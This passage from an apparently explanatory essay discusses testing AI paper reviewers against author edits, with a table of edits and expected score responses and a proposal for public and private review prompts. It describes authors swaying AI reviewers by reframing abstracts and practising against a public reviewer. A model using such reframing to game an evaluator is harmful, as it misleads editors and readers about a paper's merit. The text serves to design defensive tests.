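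A low average gain isn't enough to show that a reviewer is good, though, because a reviewer that gave every paper a 5 would show no gain and still be useless. The test should also include edits that ought to change the scores. For the invented image study, a good reviewer would respond roughly as follows.

| Edit | Appropriate response |
|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | Perhaps a higher presentation score, but nothing else |
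| Add that nobody had tried the weighting on images | Perhaps a higher contribution score |
| Call the method "a new, general way to train classifiers" | No higher contribution score, and perhaps lower soundness |
| Remove the warning about luck | Lower soundness, or a request for repeated runs |

The second and third edits both make the work sound newer, but only the third claims more than the evidence supports. An experienced researcher would have to check each edited version before the test, because an editing model might add an overclaim to a version meant to be accurate.

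Even a cautiously designed AI reviewer may need this test. Stricter review instructions lowered AI reviewers' ratings but didn't make the reviewers harder to sway. Since July 2026, TMLR has attached an AI review to every submission. The review covers only soundness and makes no recommendation, so authors have no verdict to aim for, but soundness was one of the scores that rose when researchers rewrote only the abstract.

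Testing would matter even more under one of King and Worthington's proposals, in which journals could publish an official review prompt and authors could revise until they were satisfied, then submit the final AI review with the paper. This could catch many mistakes before an editor saw them. But it would also give every author a free copy of the reviewer to practise on, and reframing experiments have produced their largest gains when authors' tools could practise on the reviewer.

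The proposal includes a second AI review that uses a prompt the journal keeps private. This should help, but probably only partly, because the papers that Yang and colleagues reframed kept more than half of their average gain when a different model reviewed them. A journal that adopts the scheme should therefore test its private reviewer on papers that authors have already revised against the public one.
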